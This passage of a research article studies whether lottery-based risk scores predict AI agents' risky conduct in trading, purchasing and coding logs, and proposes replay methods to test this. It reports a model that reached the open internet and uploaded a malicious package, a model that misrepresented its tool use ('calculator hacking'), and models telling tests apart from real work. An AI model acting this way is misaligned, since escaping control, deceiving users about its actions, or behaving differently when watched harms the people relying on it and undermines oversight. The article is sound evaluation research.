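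Nof1's findings give good reason not to read the confidence score as a probability. Qwen3-Max routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and the scores seemed unrelated to how well the models traded. If a model overstates its confidence, this calculation will make it look more risk-averse than it is. Claude also appears to have used a simpler method. In its reasoning text, it considered putting down 40% of its available cash as a deposit, and it put down very close to that amount. A model that picks a round percentage may not be weighing gains against losses the way the formula assumes.

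The price reached the target about 16 hours later. Claude nevertheless finished the season with $5,799, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

### Comparing the models in Alpha Arena

Nof1 gave all six models the same prompt and data, so differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between coding agents that developers chose for different jobs. Qwen3-Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also set its stops and targets closest to the purchase price. A $60,000 position with a stop 1% away risks $600, the same as a $20,000 position with a stop 3% away. Qwen3-Max may therefore have risked less per trade than its position sizes suggest, at least when prices did not jump past the stop. Its high confidence scores might also explain the large positions.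 Nof1 describes these patterns in words and does not report each model's average leverage or drawdown (the largest fall from a peak).

Final balances are a poor substitute for measures of risk-taking because they depend on whether the bets were right as well as on how big they were. Qwen3-Max took the largest positions and made the most money, ending with $12,231. GPT-5 took much smaller positions but lost the most, ending with $4,126.

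Nof1's choices affected the overall level of risk. In early test runs the models traded so often that fees consumed their gains. Nof1 then changed the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage and tied position size to confidence. It also told the models to maximise profit, although it showed them a measure of return per unit of risk at each step. A model may therefore have borrowed heavily because of these instructions.

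In season 1.5, the models traded US shares in four competitions. One had instructions to preserve capital and another required high leverage, so the instructions determined much of the risk. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner made money in all four, with an average gain of 12%. If the full logs are available, it would be more useful to compare each model's positions under the cautious and the aggressive instructions. Nof1 planned a second season, but no results appear to be public.

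### Agents that trade for thousands of users

In DX Terminal Pro, users deposited the cryptocurrency ETH in accounts on a public blockchain, and agents used it to trade 12 memecoins, highly volatile tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. Users could not choose the trades, but they could write a strategy and set five sliders from 1 to 5. At the lowest setting of the trade-size slider, agents spent about 2% of the available ETH on a purchase, and at the highest they spent about 95%. Because every agent used the same Qwen model, a purchase that used nearly all of an account's ETH mostly reflects the owner's instructions.

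For each decision, Barton and colleagues kept a linked record of the user's settings, the full prompt, the model's reasoning, the order, the checks on the order and the result on the blockchain. This is close to what a criterion record needs. Outsiders can inspect the settings and trades on the blockchain, but the prompts and reasoning are in the researchers' internal logs. Even the complete record covers only one model, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a lottery measure ranks models correctly.

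A mistaken belief can easily pass for a risk attitude in an agent's trades. One trading system periodically removed the least valuable token and compensated its holders. In a test before the launch, the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed shortly before its removal, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding might have been better. Someone who saw only the trades might have concluded that the agents were avoiding risk, but the prompt had emphasised the crash and not the compensation. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation first, the share of money that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test group.

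Another test moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first and changed nothing else. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. An agent's apparent caution about trading costs can therefore depend on where the prompt mentions them.

DXAP agents traded perpetual futures and could use leverage. Most used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, yet stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. These differences probably came largely from the users. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by an average of 0.425, and when a user named a figure in the strategy text, the agent's leverage followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84).

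Barton and colleagues also provide a direct test of whether agents follow anything like the portfolio rule. They sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups according to how volatile the market had been over the previous 24 hours:

| Group | Volatility per hour | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% |

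Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the last group than in the first, so the variance was about 32 times higher. If the expected return were the same, the position should shrink to one thirty-second of its size under the rule, but the median position grew. To fit the rule, agents would need to expect returns about 46 times higher in the most volatile markets, or be far less risk-averse there. It is much more likely that they did not adjust for volatility at all. In that case, a researcher could still calculate a risk aversion from each position, but it would not describe how the agent decides.

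Coders of the logs also can't treat an agent's remarks about danger as evidence of restraint. In 45% of entries, the agent stated how far the price was from the point of liquidation. The exchange later liquidated 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents mention the distance when they already intend to trade aggressively.

Most DXAP accounts used simulated money, and the simulation liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so real liquidation rates would presumably have been higher.

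### Prediction markets

Prediction markets are better for separating an agent's beliefs from its attitude to risk. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the other traders' estimate of the event's probability. Buying one is almost the same as accepting a gamble in a lottery measure, except that the agent has to estimate the probability itself. If the agent recorded that estimate before each trade, researchers could work out its risk aversion with few other assumptions.

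In Prediction Arena, agents could give reasons for their trades but did not have to. The limit on positions also makes risk aversion harder to measure. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and the agent thinks the event has a 40% chance. An agent with a risk aversion of 1 would want to spend 25% of its account on the contract, and a risk-neutral agent would want to spend everything, but the system would stop both at 15%. Every agent with a risk aversion below about 1.55 would reach the limit, so researchers could not use the log to tell these agents apart.

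The models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, an exchange where they all saw the same selection of markets. They lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves, although they traded there for only about half as long. In a separate three-day trial with simulated money, a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no trades on Kalshi but gained 6% on Polymarket. It may have found nothing on Kalshi that it thought was worth buying, so its Kalshi account alone is not good evidence that it was extremely cautious.

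### What one market period can show

These records provide limited evidence, partly because they cover so few models. A correlation between lottery scores and trading risk across the six models in Alpha Arena's first season would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also traded the same six coins during the same 17 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, so it would probably look prudent in a rising market and reckless in a falling one, even if its attitude to risk never changed.

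Chance can easily produce large differences over such a short time. If a model has no skill and its account moves 5% on a typical day, the account will typically be up or down about 20% after 17 days. Qwen3-Max's gain of 22% is close to that. Nof1 acknowledges that rankings varied from run to run, but says the differences in trading style were consistent across early trials.

The logged decisions provide less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would. Claude reconsidered its bitcoin position 443 times and kept it every time, but these were hardly 443 independent decisions. The thousands of agents in DX Terminal Pro were not independent either. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, because they shared a model and saw the same prices.

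Simulated benchmarks can cover longer periods and test every model on the same ones. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) had models write trading strategies and found that Gemini 3 Pro's were the most volatile and DeepSeek V3.2's the least. It interprets the differences as "distinct implicit risk preferences". Unrecorded beliefs are a problem here too, because a model may write an aggressive strategy if it is confident that a price signal works.

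Simulations and live trading can also give conflicting impressions of a model. *CSTrader* (2026), a testbed for trading virtual assets, describes Qwen-Max as one of the more conservative models, with low volatility. In Alpha Arena, Qwen3-Max took the largest positions. The model versions, assets and instructions differed, so neither result refutes the other, but a company that relied on one could misjudge how the model would behave in the other setting.

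Matched replay can remove differences in circumstances by giving each model the same situations. Barton and colleagues did this with several leading models and 416 situations from real operation. The models' decisions did not differ significantly in quality, but some model families repeated their choices much more consistently than others. Replay could also compare how much each model stakes from the same starting position, particularly if each model first had to state its forecast. But asking for a forecast might change the trade, so some runs should omit the question.

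Another option is to study behaviour that can be judged without knowing the agent's beliefs, such as whether it exceeds its stated risk limits. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) assessed whether agents kept to their declared risk rules, separately from whether they made money. It covers 2,627 positions, 483 of which involved real orders. This measures discipline rather than appetite for risk, since an agent with very loose rules could follow them perfectly while taking enormous risks.

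### Buying a plane ticket

Purchases raise the same problem of unrecorded beliefs. Suppose an agent can buy a traveller a non-refundable ticket for $200 or a refundable one for $260, and there is a 20% chance that she will cancel. The refundable ticket costs 0.8 × $260 = $208 on average, because she gets her money back if she cancels. An agent that buys it may be risk-averse, or it may overestimate the chance that she will cancel. Even a risk-neutral agent would choose the refundable ticket if it put that chance above 60/260, or about 23%, the point at which the two tickets cost the same on average.

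The choice is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it depends on what the agent counts as an outcome. If the trip is worth $500 to the traveller, her net gain is:

| Ticket | She travels (80%) | She cancels (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | $300 | −$200 | $200 |
| Refundable | $240 | $0 | $192 |

The refundable ticket works like insurance. It costs $8 more on average and reduces the gap between the good and bad outcomes from $500 to $240. But if the agent considers only what it spends, the non-refundable ticket is safer, because it always costs $200, while the refundable ticket costs either $260 or nothing. A risk-averse agent instructed to control spending could therefore buy the non-refundable ticket, and a coder who assumed that the refundable ticket was the cautious choice would wrongly score that purchase as risk-seeking.

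The risk aversion needed to justify paying the extra $8 also depends on the buyer's budget. It is about 5 for a traveller with $10,000 altogether, but about 500 for a company with $1 million, which is implausible. If the company's agent keeps buying refundable tickets at these prices, it is probably following a travel policy, overestimating cancellations or judging each ticket in isolation. Judging tickets in isolation would be the most useful explanation for prediction, because a lottery measure also presents each gamble in isolation.

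### Anthropic's employee marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) records a small set of real purchases by agents. The company gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. In December 2025, agents spent a week negotiating for the employees without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

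Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average. But the only version whose sales were carried out used Opus for everyone, so the comparison between models is based on hypothetical sales.

The prices reflect bargaining skill more clearly than risk attitude. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Suppose an agent has an offer of $38 and could hold out for $65 at the risk of losing the sale, and an unsold bike is worth nothing to the seller. A risk-neutral agent should hold out if it thinks the chance of success is above 38/65, or about 58%. The final price doesn't show whether an agent that took the $38 disliked the risk, expected the buyer to leave, or never thought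 of asking for more.

Agents in the marketplace also couldn't check with their users, which is one of the safest actions available to a real shopping agent. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that a single question would have prevented. Anthropic says the lack of human approval does not reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world. Like the token ladder, these purchases can't show how readily a model checks with its user.

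### Whose attitude a purchase expresses

An agent that buys a refundable ticket may be acting on its user's attitude to risk rather than its own. If the traveller has told the agent that she hates losing money, the purchase shows mainly that it followed her instructions. A good agent should choose differently for travellers with different attitudes to risk, so its record may look inconsistent even though it serves them all well.

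Such instructions do not always change how models behave. Some employees in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after accounting for their higher asking prices, on the price. Agents did follow instructions about style, including one to negotiate like an unlucky cowboy. The risk and trade-size settings in the two trading systems, however, had clear effects, perhaps because they were more specific.

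Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can convey their risk attitude to an agent. They introduce the problem with the example of buying a cheap, non-refundable flight, but their experiment involved only lotteries. The 267 participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with those of Claude Opus 4.5.

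| What Claude knew about the person | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two well-selected earlier choices were enough to work as well as the written instructions. The difference seems to come mostly from people's difficulty describing their preferences, because instructions Claude wrote from their choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. Many people also misjudged which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% chose it, not significantly more than chance.

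These results suggest that an agent's purchases will partly reflect its user and partly the model's defaults. Claude matched 65% of the choices without knowing anything about the person, and instructions added only six percentage points. The 65% shows that many choices would have been the same for any user, but it does not measure how strong the model's own risk attitude is, because some of the lotteries had an option that nearly everybody would prefer.

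Models also differ in which evidence about the user they follow. When a user's instructions conflicted with their earlier choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The two models could therefore buy different tickets for a traveller who says she is cautious but usually buys the cheapest one, even if they had the same attitude to risk. The software around the model can also affect which of the user's inputs prevails. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders generally limited what a user's written strategy could achieve, while in DXAP the written strategy often overrode the trading-frequency slider.

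A researcher has to keep the user's instructions, the purchase history and the software the same to attribute a difference in purchases to the models. Changing the instructions for the same model would show how much of the behaviour comes from the user. The lottery measure should also use the same instructions, because the models' ranking on the token ladder changed when they chose for a human instead of themselves.

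## What a comparison between measures and logs could establish

A log records what an agent did, but testing a lottery measure also requires knowing why, because many risky acts have nothing to do with the agent's attitude to risk. Even if researchers can identify the acts that reflect that attitude, they need enough models or comparable decisions to distinguish a real relationship from chance.

### Why an agent took a risky action

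When an agent runs `git reset --hard` and wipes out a developer's uncommitted edits, it may have misjudged the danger or run the command in the wrong folder. The user may have told it to discard local changes, or the permission settings may have stopped it from asking. The agent accepted a risk only if it recognised the danger, had a safer option and went ahead anyway. The log may support one explanation, and replaying the same decision can test it.

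| Cause | What the log might contain | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged danger | Reasoning that mentions a backup when none exists | Tell the model that the edits exist nowhere else |
| Slip | Reasoning that names one folder and a command that resets another | Nothing, because a slip should rarely recur |
| Instruction | A request to discard local changes | Remove the request |
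| Permission setting | A blocked question to the user, or a blocked safer command | Unblock it |
| Accepted risk | Reasoning that describes the possible loss and a safer option, then a reset | Make the loss larger or the safer option easier |

Reasoning text can help identify the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its records for models that had reached the open internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in the environment that it was not. If it did believe this, it misjudged the danger and did not knowingly accept a risk to real computers. But it might have been able to check whether its target was real before uploading the package. Acting on a doubtful belief without checking it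 is also a choice under uncertainty, so a coder should record the missed check as a separate decision point.

Replay is a better way to measure beliefs. Two copies of the model can start from the same restored moment, with one estimating the chance that the reset will destroy wanted work and the other deciding what to do. Neither copy sees the other's answer, so the question can't influence the decision. Sun and colleagues collected danger ratings and decisions in the same trial, so one may have affected the other.

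We need a fairly accurate estimate of the probability the agent assigned to a loss. Suppose an agent resets a repository without stashing the developer's edits. Stashing would have taken two minutes, and losing the edits would set the developer back eight hours. An agent that minimises expected lost time should stash if the chance of destroying wanted work is above 2/480, or about 0.4%. If the agent put that chance at 0.1%, the reset is consistent with risk neutrality. If it put the chance at 5%, the expected loss was 24 minutes, and risk neutrality can't explain the reset.

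The agent may also not care about the developer's work. To check this, researchers could tell the model that the reset will certainly destroy the edits. An agent that values the work but tolerates risk should then stash, while one that doesn't value it would still reset. A lottery score doesn't measure how much a model values a developer's work, so it can't predict resets that happen for this reason.

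### Three possible designs

Researchers could compare lottery scores with conduct in three ways.

| Design | What varies | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across models | The model, and often its users and jobs | Whether models with bolder scores act more boldly | Too few models, doing different jobs |
| Variation within one model | The decision | Whether the model's caution changes with the stakes as its lottery choices predict | Can't test a ranking of models |
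| Matched replay | Only the model | Whether scores predict choices in the same situation | No real consequences, and imperfect copies of the situation |

### Correlation across models

A company that chooses a model by its lottery score assumes that models with bolder scores also act more boldly at work. The natural way to test this is with a multilevel logistic model, which treats each decision as belonging to a particular language model:

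logit P(y_ij = 1) = β₀ + β₁s_j + γx_ij + u_j

Here, y_ij is 1 if model j takes the riskier action at decision point i, and the logit turns the probability of this into log-odds. The model's lottery score is s_j. The term x_ij stands for the circumstances, such as whether a user had to approve each command. The last term, u_j, is the part of the model's tendency towards risky actions that neither the score nor the circumstances explain, and its standard deviation across models is τ. The researcher wants to know whether β₁ differs from zero. A real analysis would also need terms for projects and sessions.

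The score s_j is the same at every decision point for a given model. Logging more decisions gives a more precise estimate of that model's rate of risky actions, but doesn't show whether other models with the same score behave similarly. If the score is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of β₁ with J models and n independent decisions each is roughly

√[(τ² + 1/(n·p(1 − p))) / (J − 1)],

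where p is the typical rate of risky actions. Suppose p is 5% and τ is 0.5, so a model one standard deviation bolder than average has a rate of about 8%.

| Models | Decisions per model | Standard error of β₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 1,000,000 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 0.13 |

Increasing the number of decisions per model from a thousand to a million barely changes the standard error, while doubling the number of models reduces it by nearly a third. An ordinary logistic regression that treated all nine million decisions as independent would give a standard error of about 0.002. Almost any difference between models, even an irrelevant one such as the length of their names, would then look like a highly significant predictor.

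The same limit applies to a simple correlation between scores and rates. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be high compared with the human studies, a comparison of nine models would give a significant result at the 5% level only about 27% of the time. Any significant result would also overestimate the correlation, because the estimate has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant.

The number of models needed for 80% power is approximately

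3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]²,

where r is the expected correlation. For a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 29 models, or more if many of them are versions of one another.

Measurement error increases the number further. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the lottery score has a reliability of 0.9 and the rate of risky actions has a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.5 then shrinks to

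0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.30,

and the required number of models rises to about 85.

Under the assumptions in the table, increasing the number of decisions per model from about 56 to 1,000 raises the reliability of the rate of risky actions from 0.4 to 0.92. The expected correlation is then about 0.46, and the number of models required falls to 36. But if models rank differently on different kinds of decision, as they did across Lim and Neo's three scenarios, a thousand decisions about deleting files would reliably measure risk-taking in file deletion but not risk-taking in general.

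### When models hardly differ

These calculations assume that the models' scores are reasonably spread out, but five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested tie at 9.50 when they choose for themselves. The score therefore could not explain any difference in how those five behave in deployment.

Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 5, account for about 96% of the variance in the nine scores. A correlation with conduct would therefore depend almost entirely on how those two behaved. If the developers using Llama happened to be mostly careless, the lottery measure could appear valid for that reason alone.

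The standard correction for range restriction shows how much the correlation weakens. If r is the correlation in a varied group and k is the restricted group's standard deviation as a fraction of the varied group's, the restricted correlation is

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

A correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28 when the spread is half the usual, and a study would then need about 100 models for 80% power. This calculation assumes the relationship is linear and the remaining variation in conduct stays the same.

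The ladder's coarse steps may be part of the problem. For four of the five tied models, the 95% interval runs from 9.02 to 9.98, so they could differ slightly. The version in which models choose for a human has about twice the spread, with a standard deviation of 0.73 tokens compared with 0.35. The high-stakes dollar gambles also separate some models that tie on the token ladder.

Better measurement won't help if the models really are alike. Sun and colleagues found that their six models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than their 100 human participants. Researchers could widen the range by adding older models, but these differ from newer ones in many other ways. Even if a varied group showed a strong correlation, it wouldn't help a company choose among five models with the same score.

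### Users, tasks and missing overlap

Differences in what models are used for can create a relationship between the measures and the logs where none exists, or hide a real one. Suppose models A and B both take the riskier action at 10% of decision points in database migrations and 1% in routine edits. If migrations make up 80% of A's decisions and 20% of B's, and routine edits make up the rest, their overall rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%, so A will look almost three times as risky even though the two models behave identically on each kind of task.

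The result of a test could reverse if companies give the dangerous jobs to models that score as cautious, or let those models run without approval.

The circumstances in x_ij can correct for these differences only if the log records them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes logging why each job took a particular route, so that analysts can later model the selection. It also warns that how a company routes jobs to models can change which tasks people submit. A better remedy is to assign jobs to models at random, within the same scaffold and with the same permissions. Users and tasks would then be similar on average for every model, and the work would still have real consequences, but the number of models would not increase.

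The models that researchers have measured also overlap little with those in the logs. None of the three most common model versions in AgentLogs is among the nine with token-ladder scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the few models with both a published measure of risk attitude and a large public log. Sun and colleagues tested it on their simulated tasks, and Richards and colleagues found that it ran 17.4% of the sessions in AgentLogs, or about 110,000. It also traded in Alpha Arena. But data from one model aren't enough to establish a correlation, and Sun and colleagues' tasks were not lotteries.

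This gap would take little effort to close while the logged models are still available. When the sure amounts are presented one at a time, the token ladder takes 550 short answers per model. The work is urgent because developers retire old versions, after which nobody can measure them.

### Variation within one model

With a single model, researchers can test whether its caution changes with the stakes as its lottery choices predict, but not whether lottery scores rank models correctly. In Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar gambles, Opus 5 became more cautious as the amounts grew, while Qwen3-8B hardly changed. If those results carry over to agents' decisions, Opus 5 should take the safer action more often when it could destroy a week's work than when it could destroy an hour's, and Qwen3-8B should behave much the same in both cases.

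More decisions are useful in this design because the size of the possible loss varies from one decision to the next. Telling a 4% rate of risky actions from a 2% rate would take about 1,140 independent decisions with small possible losses and as many with large ones, the same as when comparing two agents. Barton and colleagues ran a similar test, without a lottery measure, when they compared trades in calm and volatile markets. They found no sign of added caution in the volatile ones.

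A positive result could still have other explanations. Developers often give stricter instructions and require more approvals when an agent works near valuable data, so the agent could act more carefully there because of those rules rather than its own choices. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare decisions made under the same instructions and permissions. They would also have to estimate the possible loss from what the agent could see when it acted, not from what the developer said later.

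Such patterns may not carry over from lotteries to agents' logged decisions. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each model's decisions responded to rising danger, separately from how cautious the model was overall. The ranking of models by responsiveness changed from task to task. A model that reacts strongly to larger sums in a lottery might therefore react weakly to larger losses when it works in a command shell.

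A measure that works within a model might also not work for comparing models, and vice versa. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' ratings of their own dispositions could be used to compare models, and whether a given model's higher ratings went with stronger behaviour in matching scenarios. The relationship within models was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative.

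Researchers would also have to repeat the analysis for every model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in behaviour was specific to individual models in their capability evaluation, where models largely did badly on the same subjects. The share was about 97% in evaluations of whether agents follow policies. One agent's record may therefore be a poor guide to the situations in which another will break a rule.

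### Matched replay

In a matched replay, researchers first choose decision points from the logs without looking at what the agent did. In the Git example, they might take every case in which uncommitted edits blocked a pull, including those that ended well, because another model might behave badly in those cases.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, restores a logged situation by rerunning every recorded action from the start. Before changing anything, it checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. This works because its test environment always gives the same response to the same actions. A real shell session would often fail the check, since even a timestamp in the output would break the match.

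The alternative is to restore a saved snapshot, but snapshots are often incomplete. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the files in a coding agent's workspace, the transcript and the facts the agent has discovered. It leaves out running processes, the state of tool sessions and the `.git` folder, which contains the project's history. This snapshot could not by itself reproduce the hard-reset decision, because Git needs that folder to know which edits are uncommitted. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a fuller snapshot that also includes the state of the tools, the search index, counters and random-number generators. To reproduce a decision made on a developer's laptop, researchers might also need databases, login credentials and the responses of outside websites.

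Some systems restore only what the original agent saw. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" mode in which a new model reads the recorded tool results and does its own reasoning. This takes few resources and needs no live system, but the record contains no result for a command that the original agent never ran. If the new model decides to check for a backup first, the result of that check has to come from outside the record. Researchers could stop the replay at the new model's next command, but the model might still have carried out the reset after the check.

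Next, the researchers have the original model make the decision again several times. If the model reset in 10% of the logged cases but in only 3% of the replays, the replay has changed the decision in some way, and comparing other models under those conditions could be misleading. ReplayRCA includes a similar control, called a paired placebo, which replays the agent's original action through the same procedure and lets the agent continue from there.

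If the control works, each of the other models faces the same decision repeatedly, with the same instructions, tools and permissions. Repetition matters because a model can choose differently each time. *RippleCP* repeats unstable comparisons and keeps results that point in opposite directions. Coders label the models' choices without knowing which model made them, and the researchers then compare each model's rate of risky actions with its lottery score.

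Replay also makes it easier to find enough models, because any available model can take part, including one that has never been deployed. A study with 36 or more is therefore feasible. But the decisions still come from past work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that replaying historical work preserves historical selection, so any job the system rejected before recording it remains absent. A new model's abilities may also lead people to give it jobs that are not in the old logs.

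Errors in the restored situation are more serious than random variation in the models' choices. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) replaced some tool results with results from other runs of the same steps. Agents trained on these imperfect replays did slightly worse, and averaging two alternative runs recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. But averaging can't generally remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If the restored copy never includes the developer's untracked files, every replay will omit the same danger.

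No developer loses work when a model makes the wrong choice in a replay, but this matters mainly if the model detects the replay. People who play for imaginary payoffs know that the payoffs are imaginary. A model may mistake the replayed files for real ones, in which case it has the same reason to be careful as it would in deployment.

### A published replay of production traffic

The most relevant published replay is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release,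 the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates.

The study shows how well replay can work and how hard it is to beat a simple baseline. It used no lottery measure, so it can't show whether risk scores predict conduct.

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, which makes the high correlation less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their replay forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it did better in 8.

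The second baseline used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had provoked misbehaviour in earlier models and covered only the nine categories of disallowed content. When the real rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction 12 times out of 13 across three releases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Both sets of prompts came from real conversations, so a representative sample seems to have been more useful than a set of difficult cases.

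The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 but found 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

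Their results on detection are more encouraging. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of traditional evaluation, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A lottery prompt is probably as easy to recognise as a traditional evaluation, so a model might treat the lottery as a test and the replay as real work.

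The validated forecasts cover only chat, because the researchers excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They studied agents separately, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the damage they wanted to predict, so they had another language model simulate the results of tool calls. The simulator had access to the original session, past tool results and read-only network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session, including untracked files.

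A separate model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It picked the wrong one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the replay were also similar to its rates in the real sessions. However, a test of risky actions needs more than realism, because a believable simulated result could still be wrong about whether a backup exists.

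Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes an evaluation of destructive actions based on resampled Claude Code sessions. It tests behaviour closer to what a lottery measure would have to predict. Someone with lottery scores for the models in such an evaluation could make the comparison without building a new replay system.

Outside researchers could start with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their chat study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data, but they still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. SWE-chat might be similarly useful for coding agents, though Williams and colleagues say agentic settings would need separate validation.

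### What would count as success

A significant correlation between lottery scores and risky actions would not show that risk attitude affects those actions, because capability could produce the same correlation. Newer models tend to have more neutral lottery scores, and they probably also make fewer mistakes in the shell. Suppose lottery scores correlate at 0.7 with capability, and capability correlates at 0.6 with the rate of risky actions. Lottery scores would then correlate at 0.42 with that rate even if risk attitude had no effect, and a study of 29 models would find a significant correlation more than half the time.

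To be useful, the lottery score should predict risky actions better than a general capability score does. It should also predict them better than a direct test of the action, such as putting each model in a few hundred sandboxes with uncommitted edits and counting how often it destroys them. A direct test costs more than a lottery, but the difference is too small to justify a company accepting a worse forecast.

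Beating chance is too low a standard for a risk measure. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually behave on 23 aspects of everyday tasks and compared their answers with their actual behaviour. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. Always guessing the most common behaviour among the other models, without asking the model anything, might have done as well.

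To make a fair comparison, researchers would use one group of models to work out how a certainty equivalent translates into a rate of risky actions. They would then register predictions for a second group before looking at its logs. The registration should name the model versions, the kind of decision, the coding rules, the baselines and the scoring method. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a model took the risky action K times in N decisions and the forecast rate was p, the loss is

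−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Suppose a model destroys edits at 40 of 1,000 decision points:

| Forecast based on | Predicted rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 2% | 0.1759 |
| Lottery score | 5% | 0.1691 |
| Direct test | 3.5% | 0.1683 |

A lower loss is better, so here the lottery score predicts better than the capability score but worse than the direct test. The researchers would average these losses over all the models in the second group. If the lottery score still had a higher loss than the direct test, it would have failed as a replacement, though combining the two might improve the forecast.

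Registration does not prevent every problem. Williams and colleagues found errors in their baselines after they had seen the results. Correcting them raised the p-value for the comparison with challenging prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer treat that result as confirmatory. In a study of lottery measures, someone outside the team should check the baselines before anyone opens the logs.

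The lottery score is more likely to outperform the other measures on actions that nobody has tested directly. A sandbox test with uncommitted edits may predict resets very well but predict poorly whether an agent will delete a shared branch or overspend a budget. A general measure of risk attitude should help predict all three. Researchers could therefore register predictions for several kinds of action and test only one directly. If the lottery score predicted the others better than both the direct test and the capability score did, this would be good evidence that it measures something general.

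### What would count as failure

A null result from nine models would not show that the measure had failed. If the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.66 to 0.66, which is consistent with both a useless measure and a very good one. With 85 models, the interval would run from about −0.21 to 0.21. The measure would fail if a study of that size, with reliable rates and a reasonable spread of scores, found that it predicted no better than the baselines. It would also fail if it worked only on the models used to fit the relationship.

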